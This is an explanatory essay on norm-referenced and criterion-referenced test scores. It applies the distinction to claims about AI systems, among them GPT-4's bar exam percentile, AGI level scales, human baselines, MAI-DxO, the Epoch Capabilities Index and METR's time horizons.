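# Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced testing, and claims of "human-level" AI

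## What is the difference between norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores?

There are two standard ways to interpret a test score. A norm-referenced interpretation compares the score with those of a defined group of people, called the norm group, such as "this pupil spelled better than 78% of pupils in the same grade." A criterion-referenced interpretation describes what the test-taker can do in a defined set of tasks, called the criterion domain, without comparing them with anyone else, such as "this pupil can spell about 90% of the words on the year's list." The American psychologist Robert Glaser named criterion-referenced measurement in the early 1960s, and testing specialists have argued since about how far the two interpretations can be separated.

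The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, the US professional body for testing specialists, ties norm-referenced interpretation to "a specified reference population" and criterion-referenced interpretation to "some defined criterion domain". Each interpretation is possible only once someone has specified the relevant population or domain.

For a long time, testers mostly interpreted scores by comparing test takers with a population. *Reporting Scores and Other Results* (Zenisky, O'Donnell and Hambleton, 2025), a chapter in the field's main handbook, describes norm-referencing as the unofficial rule for most well-known tests of the twentieth century. It links the later move toward criterion-referenced testing to the movement for curriculum standards in schools.

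### One score read both ways

James Popham's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), a retrospective on fifty years of the idea, uses a spelling test to show the contrast. A class spends the year studying 250 hard words, then takes a test on a representative sample of them. Suppose the test has 50 words and one pupil spells 45 correctly.

For the criterion-referenced reading, the 250 words are the domain, and the share correct on the test is an estimate of the share the pupil knows. With x correct answers out of n:

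estimated mastery = x / n = 45 / 50 = 90%

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.042

Here p is the estimated share, 0.9. The standard error is how far the estimate would typically be from the true share if the teacher drew the 50 words at random. The pupil therefore knows 90% of the list, give or take about 4 percentage points, or about 225 words, give or take 10. The exact standard error is slightly lower, 3.8 points, because 50 words are a fifth of the list. The formula covers only chance in which words were drawn, not other sources of error such as a headache on the day or a teacher who mumbles.

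For the norm-referenced reading, the usual measure is the percentile rank, the percentage of the norm group that scored below the pupil, counting half of those who tied:

percentile rank = 100 × (B + E/2) / N

B is the number of people in the norm group who scored lower, E is the number who scored the same, and N is the size of the group. Popham says the pupil with 90% correct might be at the 78th, 98th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the norm group spells. The counts below are invented to produce those three ranks.

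| Norm group of 200 pupils | Scored below 45 | Scored exactly 45 | Percentile rank | Estimated mastery of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong spellers | 50 | 20 | 30 | 90% |
| Mixed group | 150 | 12 | 78 | 90% |
| Weak spellers | 194 | 4 | 98 | 90% |

Every row describes the same pupil giving the same answers. A parent who hears only "98th percentile" can't tell whether the child spells most of the list or less than half of it, because either result could rank high in a weak group. If the parent hears only "90%", they don't know whether that score is unusual.

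Percentile ranks are also unevenly spaced, so equal gains in percentile can reflect different gains in score. If scores follow a bell curve, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile requires a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, while moving from the 89th to the 99th requires more than four times as much.

### Rankings fail when nearly everyone succeeds

Glaser began with norm-referenced testing. According to Popham, he tested trainees for bomber crews during the Second World War and interpreted each score by comparing it with the scores of earlier trainees. The scores were well spread over the whole range, which suited the armed forces because they had to rank trainees for a limited number of openings.

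After the war Glaser studied with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, and by the late 1950s he had become an advocate of programmed instruction. Students worked through material in small steps, got immediate feedback, and had to complete each step correctly before going on. Designers kept revising the material until it worked, often for nearly everyone. This made it hard for testers to rank students, because scores differ very little when almost everyone in the norm group has learned almost everything.

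In an invented example, 200 pupils take a spelling test after an excellent course. Of these, 120 score 50 out of 50, 50 score 49, 20 score 48, and 10 score lower. By the formula above, a perfect paper has a percentile rank of 70. One misspelled word drops a pupil to about the 28th percentile, and two drop the pupil to the 10th. The ranks therefore make a difference of one or two words, which might disappear or reverse on another day, look like a large difference in ability.

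Glaser explained the difference in a short 1963 article, *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes*. He had used the term "criterion-referenced" a year earlier in *Proficiency Measurement*, a chapter written with David Klaus, but later writers start from the 1963 article. Glaser described achievement as a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance. What a student does during the test shows where the student is on that continuum. The tester has to identify the behaviours that belong to each level, so that a score can be translated into things the student can and cannot do. Glaser argued that comparing classmates shows which student is more proficient, but not how proficient either of them is.

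A scale of this kind had existed for handwriting since 1910. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes how the psychologist Edward Thorndike had judges rank samples of children's handwriting, then averaged the rankings into a scale. It ran from a quality better than any pupil should be expected to produce down to one "so bad as to be intolerable". A teacher can place a new page on such a scale by comparing it with the samples, without knowing how the rest of the class writes. But the scale still depended on a population, because the samples came from schoolchildren and the judges had ranked them against each other.

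### What the criterion-referenced reading requires

Glaser's continuum was more an idea than a method for building tests. Glaser and Anthony Nitko supplied more of the method in *Measurement in Learning and Instruction* (1971), where they set two conditions. The tester must specify the domain of tasks before building the test, and the tasks on the test must be a representative sample from that domain. A score supports a conclusion about the untested tasks in the domain only if both conditions are met.

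Arithmetic is the friendliest case, and Glaser and Nitko used a domain of 111,000 addition problems. Columns of three, four or five single-digit numbers make exactly that many, because each place in a column can hold any of ten digits:

10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ = 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,000

No child will ever attempt every problem in the domain. But the rule generates all of those problems and nothing else, so a tester can draw 50 at random and justifiably apply the x/n estimate.

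Even in this well-defined domain, a random sample may not be representative in the way a teacher needs. Nine-tenths of the problems have five numbers in the column, and fewer than one in a hundred have three. A simple random draw of 50 would contain about 45 five-number problems and quite possibly no three-number ones. If a teacher cares equally about all three lengths, the tester has to sample each length separately and weight the results. The tester has to make that choice based on what the domain is for, because random sampling doesn't settle it.

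Most school subjects have no rule for generating test items, so describing the domain is the hard part. According to Popham, objectives in the 1960s were often so brief that teachers misread them, and some specialists then wrote domain descriptions of three or five single-spaced pages each, which busy teachers did not read. Broad domains cause similar trouble. Popham cites a reading test whose makers planned to report whether students could "read closely and analytically" across increasingly complex texts. A score on that domain is criterion-referenced in form, but a teacher would struggle to say which tasks it covers.

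The sampling condition also conflicts with how ranking tests are usually built. An item that every pupil answers correctly adds nothing to a ranking. If a share p of pupils gets an item right, the variance of scores on that item is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half succeed, under 0.05 when 95% succeed, and zero when all do. To spread out scores, testers therefore keep items of medium difficulty, especially those that strong pupils get right and weak pupils get wrong, and discard the easy ones.

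If 95% of pupils can spell each of 150 easier words on the earlier list of 250, and 50% can spell each of the 100 harder ones, the average pupil can spell about 77% of the list. A tester who wants to spread out the scores takes all 50 test words from the harder 100, and the average pupil now scores 25 out of 50. This probably makes the test better at ranking pupils, but it underestimates how much of the whole list the average pupil can spell by 27 percentage points. The standard error doesn't include this error, because its formula assumes that the words were drawn at random from the whole list. The distortion is worst where teaching has gone well, because the tester first discards the words that every pupil has learned.

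Popham and T. R. Husek pointed out in *Implications of Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (1969) that the usual statistics for judging items and reliability (the consistency of scores) depend on differences among test-takers. When all students have mastered the material, those statistics can make a test look poor even though it is working as intended. Popham and Husek gave the example of a dog owner who measures how high the dog can jump to decide how high to build a fence. Comparing the dog with other dogs would not help the owner decide.

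### The label belongs to the interpretation

Popham regards the terms "norm-referenced test" and "criterion-referenced test" as a mistake that took hold in the 1970s. Popham imagines a school district that builds a test to find out how far each pupil has mastered three mathematical skills. After some years the district has enough results to draw up tables of norms, so it can also report how each pupil compares with earlier ones. This adds a second interpretation without changing any of the test's items.

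William Angoff had reached a similar view about the SAT, a test famous for ranking college applicants. In *Criterion-Referencing, Norm-Referencing, and the SAT* (1974), he argued that SAT scores can reasonably be read as both norm-referenced and criterion-referenced, and that the two readings do not conflict. The argument depends on the test's scale staying the same over time. An inch is useful because its length stays fixed while people gain experience with it, and a stable test scale can acquire meaning in the same way.

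This seems right, but familiarity with a scale is weaker than what Glaser and Nitko asked for. An admissions officer may learn over the years what students with a certain score tend to manage, but that knowledge does not turn the score into a percentage of any domain. The spelling example also shows that the choice of items can leave one interpretation sound and the other badly wrong, whatever the test is called. Popham grants that developers build tests with one kind of inference in mind. So the practical question about a given test is which interpretations its construction supports.

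### "Criterion" as a domain and as a pass mark

The other confusion is about the word "criterion". Many people take it to mean a pass mark, so they think a criterion-referenced test is one that you pass or fail. *Standards and Criteria* (Glass, 1977) traced how that meaning took over. Glaser had used "criterion" for the behaviour that gives a point on the continuum its meaning. Meanwhile, Robert Mager's handbook *Preparing Instructional Objectives* (1962) taught teachers to write a minimum acceptable performance into every objective, such as solving at least seven linear equations in thirty minutes. Popham and Husek then explained "criterion" as a performance standard in 1969, and over the following years much of the profession came to understand it as a cut score, the score that separates passing from failing.

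Glass is a little generous to Glaser in saying that others blurred a clear idea. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, found two ideas in the 1963 article, absolute standards and test content specified as behaviour, and quoted Glaser's call to "behaviorally specify minimum levels of performance". Later authors stressed one idea or the other, which in Livingston's view is why they gave different answers to the same technical questions. Popham agrees that the original was ambiguous and admits that the 1969 article with Husek did nothing to fix it. By Popham's account, most specialists had settled on the domain meaning by the end of the 1970s, but the pass-mark meaning gradually returned. NCME now lists comparison to a cut score among its examples of criterion-referenced interpretation.

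The two meanings call for different evidence. The claim that a pupil knows about 90% of the list depends on the domain and the sampling. Calling the pupil proficient also depends on someone's decision that 90% is enough, and how panels make such decisions is itself contested. A pass mark discards information, since pupils with 45 and 50 correct receive the same result. It also produces many errors near the line. A pupil who knows exactly 90% of the list will score below 45 on more than a third of randomly drawn 50-word tests, and would fail each of those tests at a school with a 90% pass mark.

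### Filling places and certifying competence

Whether to use a norm-referenced or criterion-referenced reading depends mostly on the decision the score will inform. When places are limited, applicants have to be compared with each other, and a ranking does this directly. Moses notes that admissions tests have relatively long scales, which let colleges make fine distinctions between applicants, while certification and licensing programmes sort people at cut points meant to show enough knowledge and skill to practise. Popham prefers the criterion-referenced reading but still sees a use for rankings, including within schools, for instance to find the pupils who would gain most from remedial help.

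A ranking used this way doesn't set a minimum level of skill. *Setting Standards*, a paper on mastery testing, accepts a relative rule when the number of people to certify is fixed, but adds that such a rule selects the most able candidates and "does not guarantee the skill level of any of them". Suppose an air force has 40 training seats and gives them to the top 40 of 200 applicants. It will turn away people who would have flown well if the applicants are strong that year, and admit some who cannot if they are weak.

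A licensing board needs a fixed minimum standard, because a surgeon who came top of a poor class may still not be competent. But a fixed pass mark means the board can't control how many candidates qualify. Every candidate may pass in one year and hardly any in the next. If the board moves the mark so that the usual share passes, it has gone back to ranking candidates.

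## Which humans is an AI system compared with when it is called "human-level"?

"Human-level" is a norm-referenced claim, so nobody can check it without knowing which people the AI system is compared with. Developers and journalists often leave that out. One long-standing definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) objects that this definition leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?"

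### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported "human-level performance" on a range of professional and academic tests. The most widely publicised result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers used by many US states. OpenAI put GPT-4's score "around the top 10% of test takers".

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out which test takers GPT-4 had been compared with. OpenAI's technical report cites no source for the percentile, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. In a footnote to a draft, the researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration". Illinois used to publish such charts, and its chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking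 it after failing in July. In the Illinois data, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

The exam is marked out of 400, with half the marks for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4's reported total was 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 on the essays. The most common cut score is 270. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile rank as follows.

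| Norm group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays | Above the 270 cut score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th | Yes |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th | Yes |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | Yes |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | Yes |

Martínez had to model the last two groups, because no official distribution exists for them. The model is a bell curve centred on the first-time takers' average of 287.6, with a spread worked back from New York's own cut score and pass rate:

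standard deviation = (cut score − mean) / z

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the cut score, negative if the cut score is below the mean, and it follows from the share of candidates who fail. Martínez's published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. On this curve about 31% of first-time takers score below 270 and about 62% score below 298. Removing those who failed leaves 69% of the group, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of those 69 points:

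(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 31 / 69 ≈ 45%

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, which matches the paper's figure for a score of 300. With either figure, GPT-4's rank falls from the top tenth to just below the middle, although its answers are the same.

GPT-4 passes in every row, provided its score is right. Martínez reran the multiple-choice half and got 75.6% correct, against 75.7% originally. The essay score is less certain, because the graders were lawyers with no reported training in bar grading, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official rubric. Still, GPT-4 would fail only if its essay score were below 112, a drop of 28 points. That would put its essays at roughly the 4th percentile of first-time takers, and lenient marking seems unlikely to explain a difference that large.

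The percentile is much less stable, even when the norm group is fixed. When Martínez gave GPT-4 each question with almost no instructions, its multiple-choice score was at the 64th percentile of first-time takers. A prompt with worked examples raised the score to the 87th percentile.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. The two sides disagree partly about what the number is for. NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes Martínez, who suggested first-time takers as the fairest group, or those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. February takers are hard to justify as the comparison group for any purpose.

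### Percentiles as levels of AI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a general scale that rates an AI system by its percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of that group, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans. A revision in September 2025 uses "Exceptional" for what the first version called "Virtuoso".

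Restricting the group to skilled adults makes an enormous difference when the skill is rare. Suppose 1% of adults have a skill and everyone else scores lower. Out of 10,000 adults, 100 have it. The median skilled adult outscores the 9,900 without the skill and about 50 of those with it, so 9,950 in all, or 99.5%. In general, if a share s of adults have the skill, and a system outscores a share q of them:

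percentile among all adults = 100 × (1 − s × (1 − q))

| Level | Percentile among skilled adults | Among all adults, if half have the skill | Among all adults, if 1% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th | 75th | 99.5th |
| Expert | 90th | 95th | 99.9th |
| Exceptional | 99th | 99.5th | 99.99th |

The last column shows why headlines can mislead. A system that "beats 99% of people" at reading X-rays might still be worse than every radiologist.

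Morris and colleagues don't always keep to their own norm group. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its images are better than "most people are able to draw", which compares it with the public, many of whom can't draw at all. For the lowest AI level, "Emerging", they openly use a different group, unskilled humans. They also give no rule for who counts as skilled. Fluency in English is a fairly clear condition, but skilled programmers could include anyone who has finished a beginner's course or only people who are paid to program, and the median would differ greatly between those two groups.

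A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses yet another comparison group. It proposes testing AI systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and comparing them with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The aim is to cover the full range of human ability while also predicting performance on real tasks that depend on adult knowledge and schooling. Such a sample suits broad faculties that everyone has to some degree, but it would work poorly for specialist skills. If only 1% of the sample had a skill, a system at the 99th percentile would still fall short of "Competent" on the 2023 scale.

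*A Definition of AGI* compares AI systems with "a well-educated adult" and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% against that standard. Other scales compare systems with the whole world population. So two systems could both be "human-level" under published definitions even if one were far more capable than the other.

### How carefully do developers measure people?

Comparing an AI system with a norm group requires a human baseline, the measured performance of a sample of people on the tasks given to the system. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) draws on measurement theory and the literature on AI evaluation to develop a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines, and applies it to 115 published ones. It concludes that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure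 differences between people and AI reliably, although developers often claim "super-human" performance based on them.

STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, is more specific. A developer that uses a human baseline should describe the people and how it recruited them. It should also report their scores, explain any differences between their test and the AI system's, and describe how it elicited their performance. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer some other comparison.

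Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies used versions of a test in which the model troubleshoots virology experiments, but only OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores on it. Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals, which the other two left out, but no human expert scores on any of its chemical and biological tests. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models.

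The original report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than the older models, but not how any of them compared with trained biologists. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

Their fix also has a flaw, which they point out. On the virology test, the experts had to pick every correct answer, while Gemini only had to choose one. o3 scored 59% when it had to choose one answer and 44% when it had to pick every correct one, though the questions differed slightly between the two versions. Comparing a model's score on the easier version with experts' scores on the harder one could therefore make the model look much better than it is.

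### MAI-DxO and the generalist doctors

Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026 on MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft announced the results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The claim is a good one to test because the reporting on it includes most of the information a reader should look for.

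*"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives results on 304 of the hardest cases, which came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Doctors without reference material were right in 22%, and doctors with textbooks and web search in 36%. On a separate set of US emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

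The system is therefore nearly four times as accurate as doctors, or 2.3 times, or 1.7 times, depending on which tools the doctors had and which cases they saw. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), an earlier announcement, used the largest kind of multiple, reporting that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as "a group of experienced physicians". The 36% seems the better baseline for most purposes, since doctors can look things up at work.

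The doctors in the 2026 study were general practitioners and general internists. In a hospital, cases this hard would normally go to specialists or teams from several specialties, which the study didn't test. Revell (2026) identified the norm group in the headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. The comparison is sensible for a clinic without access to specialists. It can't support a claim of "superintelligence", which in the Morris scheme requires a system to outperform everyone, including specialists.

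EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the evaluation was a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a hospital study with real patients in Boston.

### When the system outscores everyone

A percentile rank can't exceed 100, so once a system beats every person in the sample, its rank is the same whether it solves one more problem than the best person or ten times as many. Morris and colleagues put the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish in the same "Superhuman" category, so a chess player couldn't tell from the label which is stronger.

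The ceiling can also be lower than it looks, because the best person in a sample is rarely the best person alive. If testers draw 50 people at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the top 1% of the population is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a system outscores all 50 people in a sample, quite possibly none of them was in the top 1%. Testers would need about 300 people to cut that chance to 5%. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They considered requiring a system to match the sample's highest score in every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They advise further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system that scores at the 99th percentile in every faculty.

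### Do human tests measure the same thing in AI?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer can learn something from a short exam about abilities it didn't test. The AI researcher John Burden gives the example of Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the missing piece of an abstract pattern. It takes under an hour, but psychologists use it to measure general reasoning because people's scores on it correlate with their performance on many other tasks. A programmer could write software that only solves these puzzles. It might score at the 99th percentile, but its score would not be evidence of general reasoning.

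Language models are much broader than that, but their abilities don't group together as people's do. Martínez noted that GPT-4 beat its predecessor by 80 percentile points on the bar exam (by OpenAI's figures), by 40 on the law school admission test, and by none on the writing section of the graduate school admission test. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American students take in high school, GPT-4 placed between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

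Newer models still have such gaps. In November 2026 Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 simple prompts with tasks such as counting objects or reading a sign. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the exam tests whether a model answers correctly every time, since the same models already excel at complex mathematics and coding. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. We assume that anyone with a mathematics degree can count blocks, but we can't assume the same of an AI system that excels at mathematics.

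Martínez also doubts that the bar exam measures legal competence well even in people, since practising lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. Human candidates sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed a huge body of text in training and so in effect took it "open-book". Passing an exam that requires recall can indicate years of study in a person, but recall may be the easiest part for a language model.

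Human tests can still be useful for AI. Morris and colleagues would allow tests from psychology into an AGI benchmark, but only after someone has checked that they suit computing systems. Burnell and colleagues want several tasks in different formats for each faculty, kept private so that models can't have seen the answers in training. They also say developers still have to test a system on the actual work it will do. That seems right, and it means much of the evidence that a system can do the work has to come from those tests rather than from comparisons with human scores.

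### Is replacing people the right comparison?

Despite these doubts, people need some reference point. A minister or a hospital manager cannot interpret a score of 44% on a virology test on its own. Wei and colleagues call human baselines vital for users and policymakers who have to interpret AI evaluations, and they respond to bad baselines by calling for better ones. The Gemini case supports them, because the expert scores that had been missing showed that the model had reached expert performance on some of the tests, which is clearly relevant to safety.

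Machine-learning researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that this convention makes replacing people the implicit goal. Benchmarks steer research, so developers build substitutes for workers and neglect abilities that a good colleague needs, such as asking questions or admitting uncertainty. Kulveit and colleagues accept that standalone tests have a place, but they would rather ask how much more a person can achieve with the system than without it.

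The economic part of this argument is hard to test, since companies have strong commercial reasons to automate regardless of the benchmarks. The measurement part has better support. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that the most accurate AI system can make a human-AI team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will be wrong. In such cases, ranking systems by their accuracy when working alone would favor the one that works less well with people.

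Testing human-AI teams is slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues propose cheap standalone tests for basic screening, simulated users while a system is in development, and trials with real people for systems close to deployment. They admit that simulated users probably underrepresent human biases and tiredness.

A team test still requires a choice of norm group, because someone has to pick the people who work with the AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Chan in which non-experts who used a language model for feedback on their own writing came closer to expert quality. When experts let the model do the main drafting, their work got worse. Researchers who recruited only non-experts and researchers who recruited only experts could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the value of AI help.

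## Can AI systems be scored against fixed standards instead?

Developers compare AI systems with each other as well as with people, usually on public leaderboards. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that these rankings are also norm-referenced, and that AI models make a poor norm group. A percentile among pupils is informative because there are millions of pupils, and next year's will be much like this year's. There are only a few leading AI models, because they cost so much to train, and each generation differs from the last. It is also unclear which models belong to the same population. Two models might share a design but not their training data, or share both and differ only in fine-tuning (extra training for particular uses), and researchers can't yet say how alike such models are.

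Burden wants evaluation to move towards criterion-referenced measures, which compare a system with "a fixed and sufficient standard". This is harder, because the tester has to understand the property being measured. A tester can rank two models on a reasoning test without knowing exactly what reasoning consists of, but needs to know that to describe levels of reasoning. Mazes are an easy case. Instead of reporting the share of test mazes a system solved, a tester could report the largest maze it can reliably solve. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test wouldn't change that result.

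Burden accepts that comparing models is useful for tracking progress. Such comparisons also help a company choose between two models, though they don't show whether either is good enough for the job.

### Why a benchmark percentage isn't enough

A benchmark score of 80% meets Glaser and Nitko's conditions for a criterion-referenced score only if someone has specified the domain and drawn a representative sample from it. Reporting the score without comparing it to other systems' scores is not enough. Burden complains that researchers often assemble benchmarks from whatever data is available.

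Burden gives the example of HELM, a large collection of tests for language models that he considers better than most. The original version tests sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative) only on English-language film reviews, and summarising only on news articles. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system would handle customer complaints or scientific papers. It might not even show skill with film reviews, because Burden imagines a system that can't analyse sentiment at all but identifies the film and looks up its average rating online. HELM's developers partly guard against this by including reviews with small edits that reverse the verdict.

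The percentage also depends on the mix of tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes average performance as a weighted sum:

average performance = Σ p(μ) × R(μ)

Here μ is a task, R(μ) is the system's expected result on it, and p(μ) is the probability of drawing that task. Suppose a system solves 95% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. Its score on a benchmark with 80% easy tasks, and then on one with 20% easy tasks, would be:

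0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 35%

Both scores are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the mix can't learn much from either. Hernández-Orallo adds that researchers often choose the problems they test their own methods on, which can make an average score closer to a best case.

A few fields have standards that avoid these problems. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, give the example of the Shannon limit, which is the mathematical bound on reliable communication over a noisy channel. Engineers can measure how close a design comes to the best possible one without comparing it with human performance. But Varshney and colleagues note that researchers often can't work out such a limit for AI systems that learn from data. Evaluators usually go back to comparing these systems with people.

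### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. The simplest version is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is a model's expected score on a benchmark. If the model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, p is 50%. A model gets a high ability estimate by doing well on benchmarks where other models do badly.

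Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any predictions, so the scale's starting point is arbitrary. The size of a unit is arbitrary too. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

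In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, against a previous best of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Six days later, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a lead of 5 points equals about four months of progress. But a software firm can't tell from a score of 174 which tasks the model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as the trade-off of combining so many benchmarks.

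The index is more stable than a leaderboard position, since a model doesn't lose points just because a better one appears. As Angoff argued about the SAT, people can learn from experience what scores on a stable scale mean. Burden's objection still partly applies, because the difficulty estimates come from a small and constantly changing set of models. New results can alter a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and with it the scores of older models. The calculation doesn't use human scores, although people wrote many of the questions.

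### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon is not how long the model can work, and models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

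The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results automatically. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. METR then runs each AI model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian write as:

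log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length for people and p is the model's chance of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so:

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

On this curve, a hypothetical model with a time horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 would have a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 23% for a sixteen-hour task. Its 80% time horizon would be only about 48 minutes, so someone who needs reliable work should expect it to handle much shorter tasks than the four-hour figure suggests.

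The curve also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon is closer to a criterion-referenced score than an index score is, because it describes the tasks a model can do rather than ranking the model among engineers. But it measures the length of those tasks by how long people take to do them. If METR had timed beginners who took twice as long on every task, every model's horizon would double with no change in what the models did. METR compares the professionals it timed to new hires, because they don't know the project, and someone who did know it would often be quicker. Nguyen and Fithian add that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates, because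 METR had no usable timings for those tasks.

The domain matters just as much. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks, such as working through a screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A claim of a four-hour horizon is therefore incomplete unless it specifies that it applies to software tasks like those tested.

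Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale don't always mean equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks, replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, but that could change as evaluators add longer tasks.

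By early 2026 METR was running short of hard tasks. In March METR (2026) said that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and for older models by less. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

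In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

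### The Remote Labor Index

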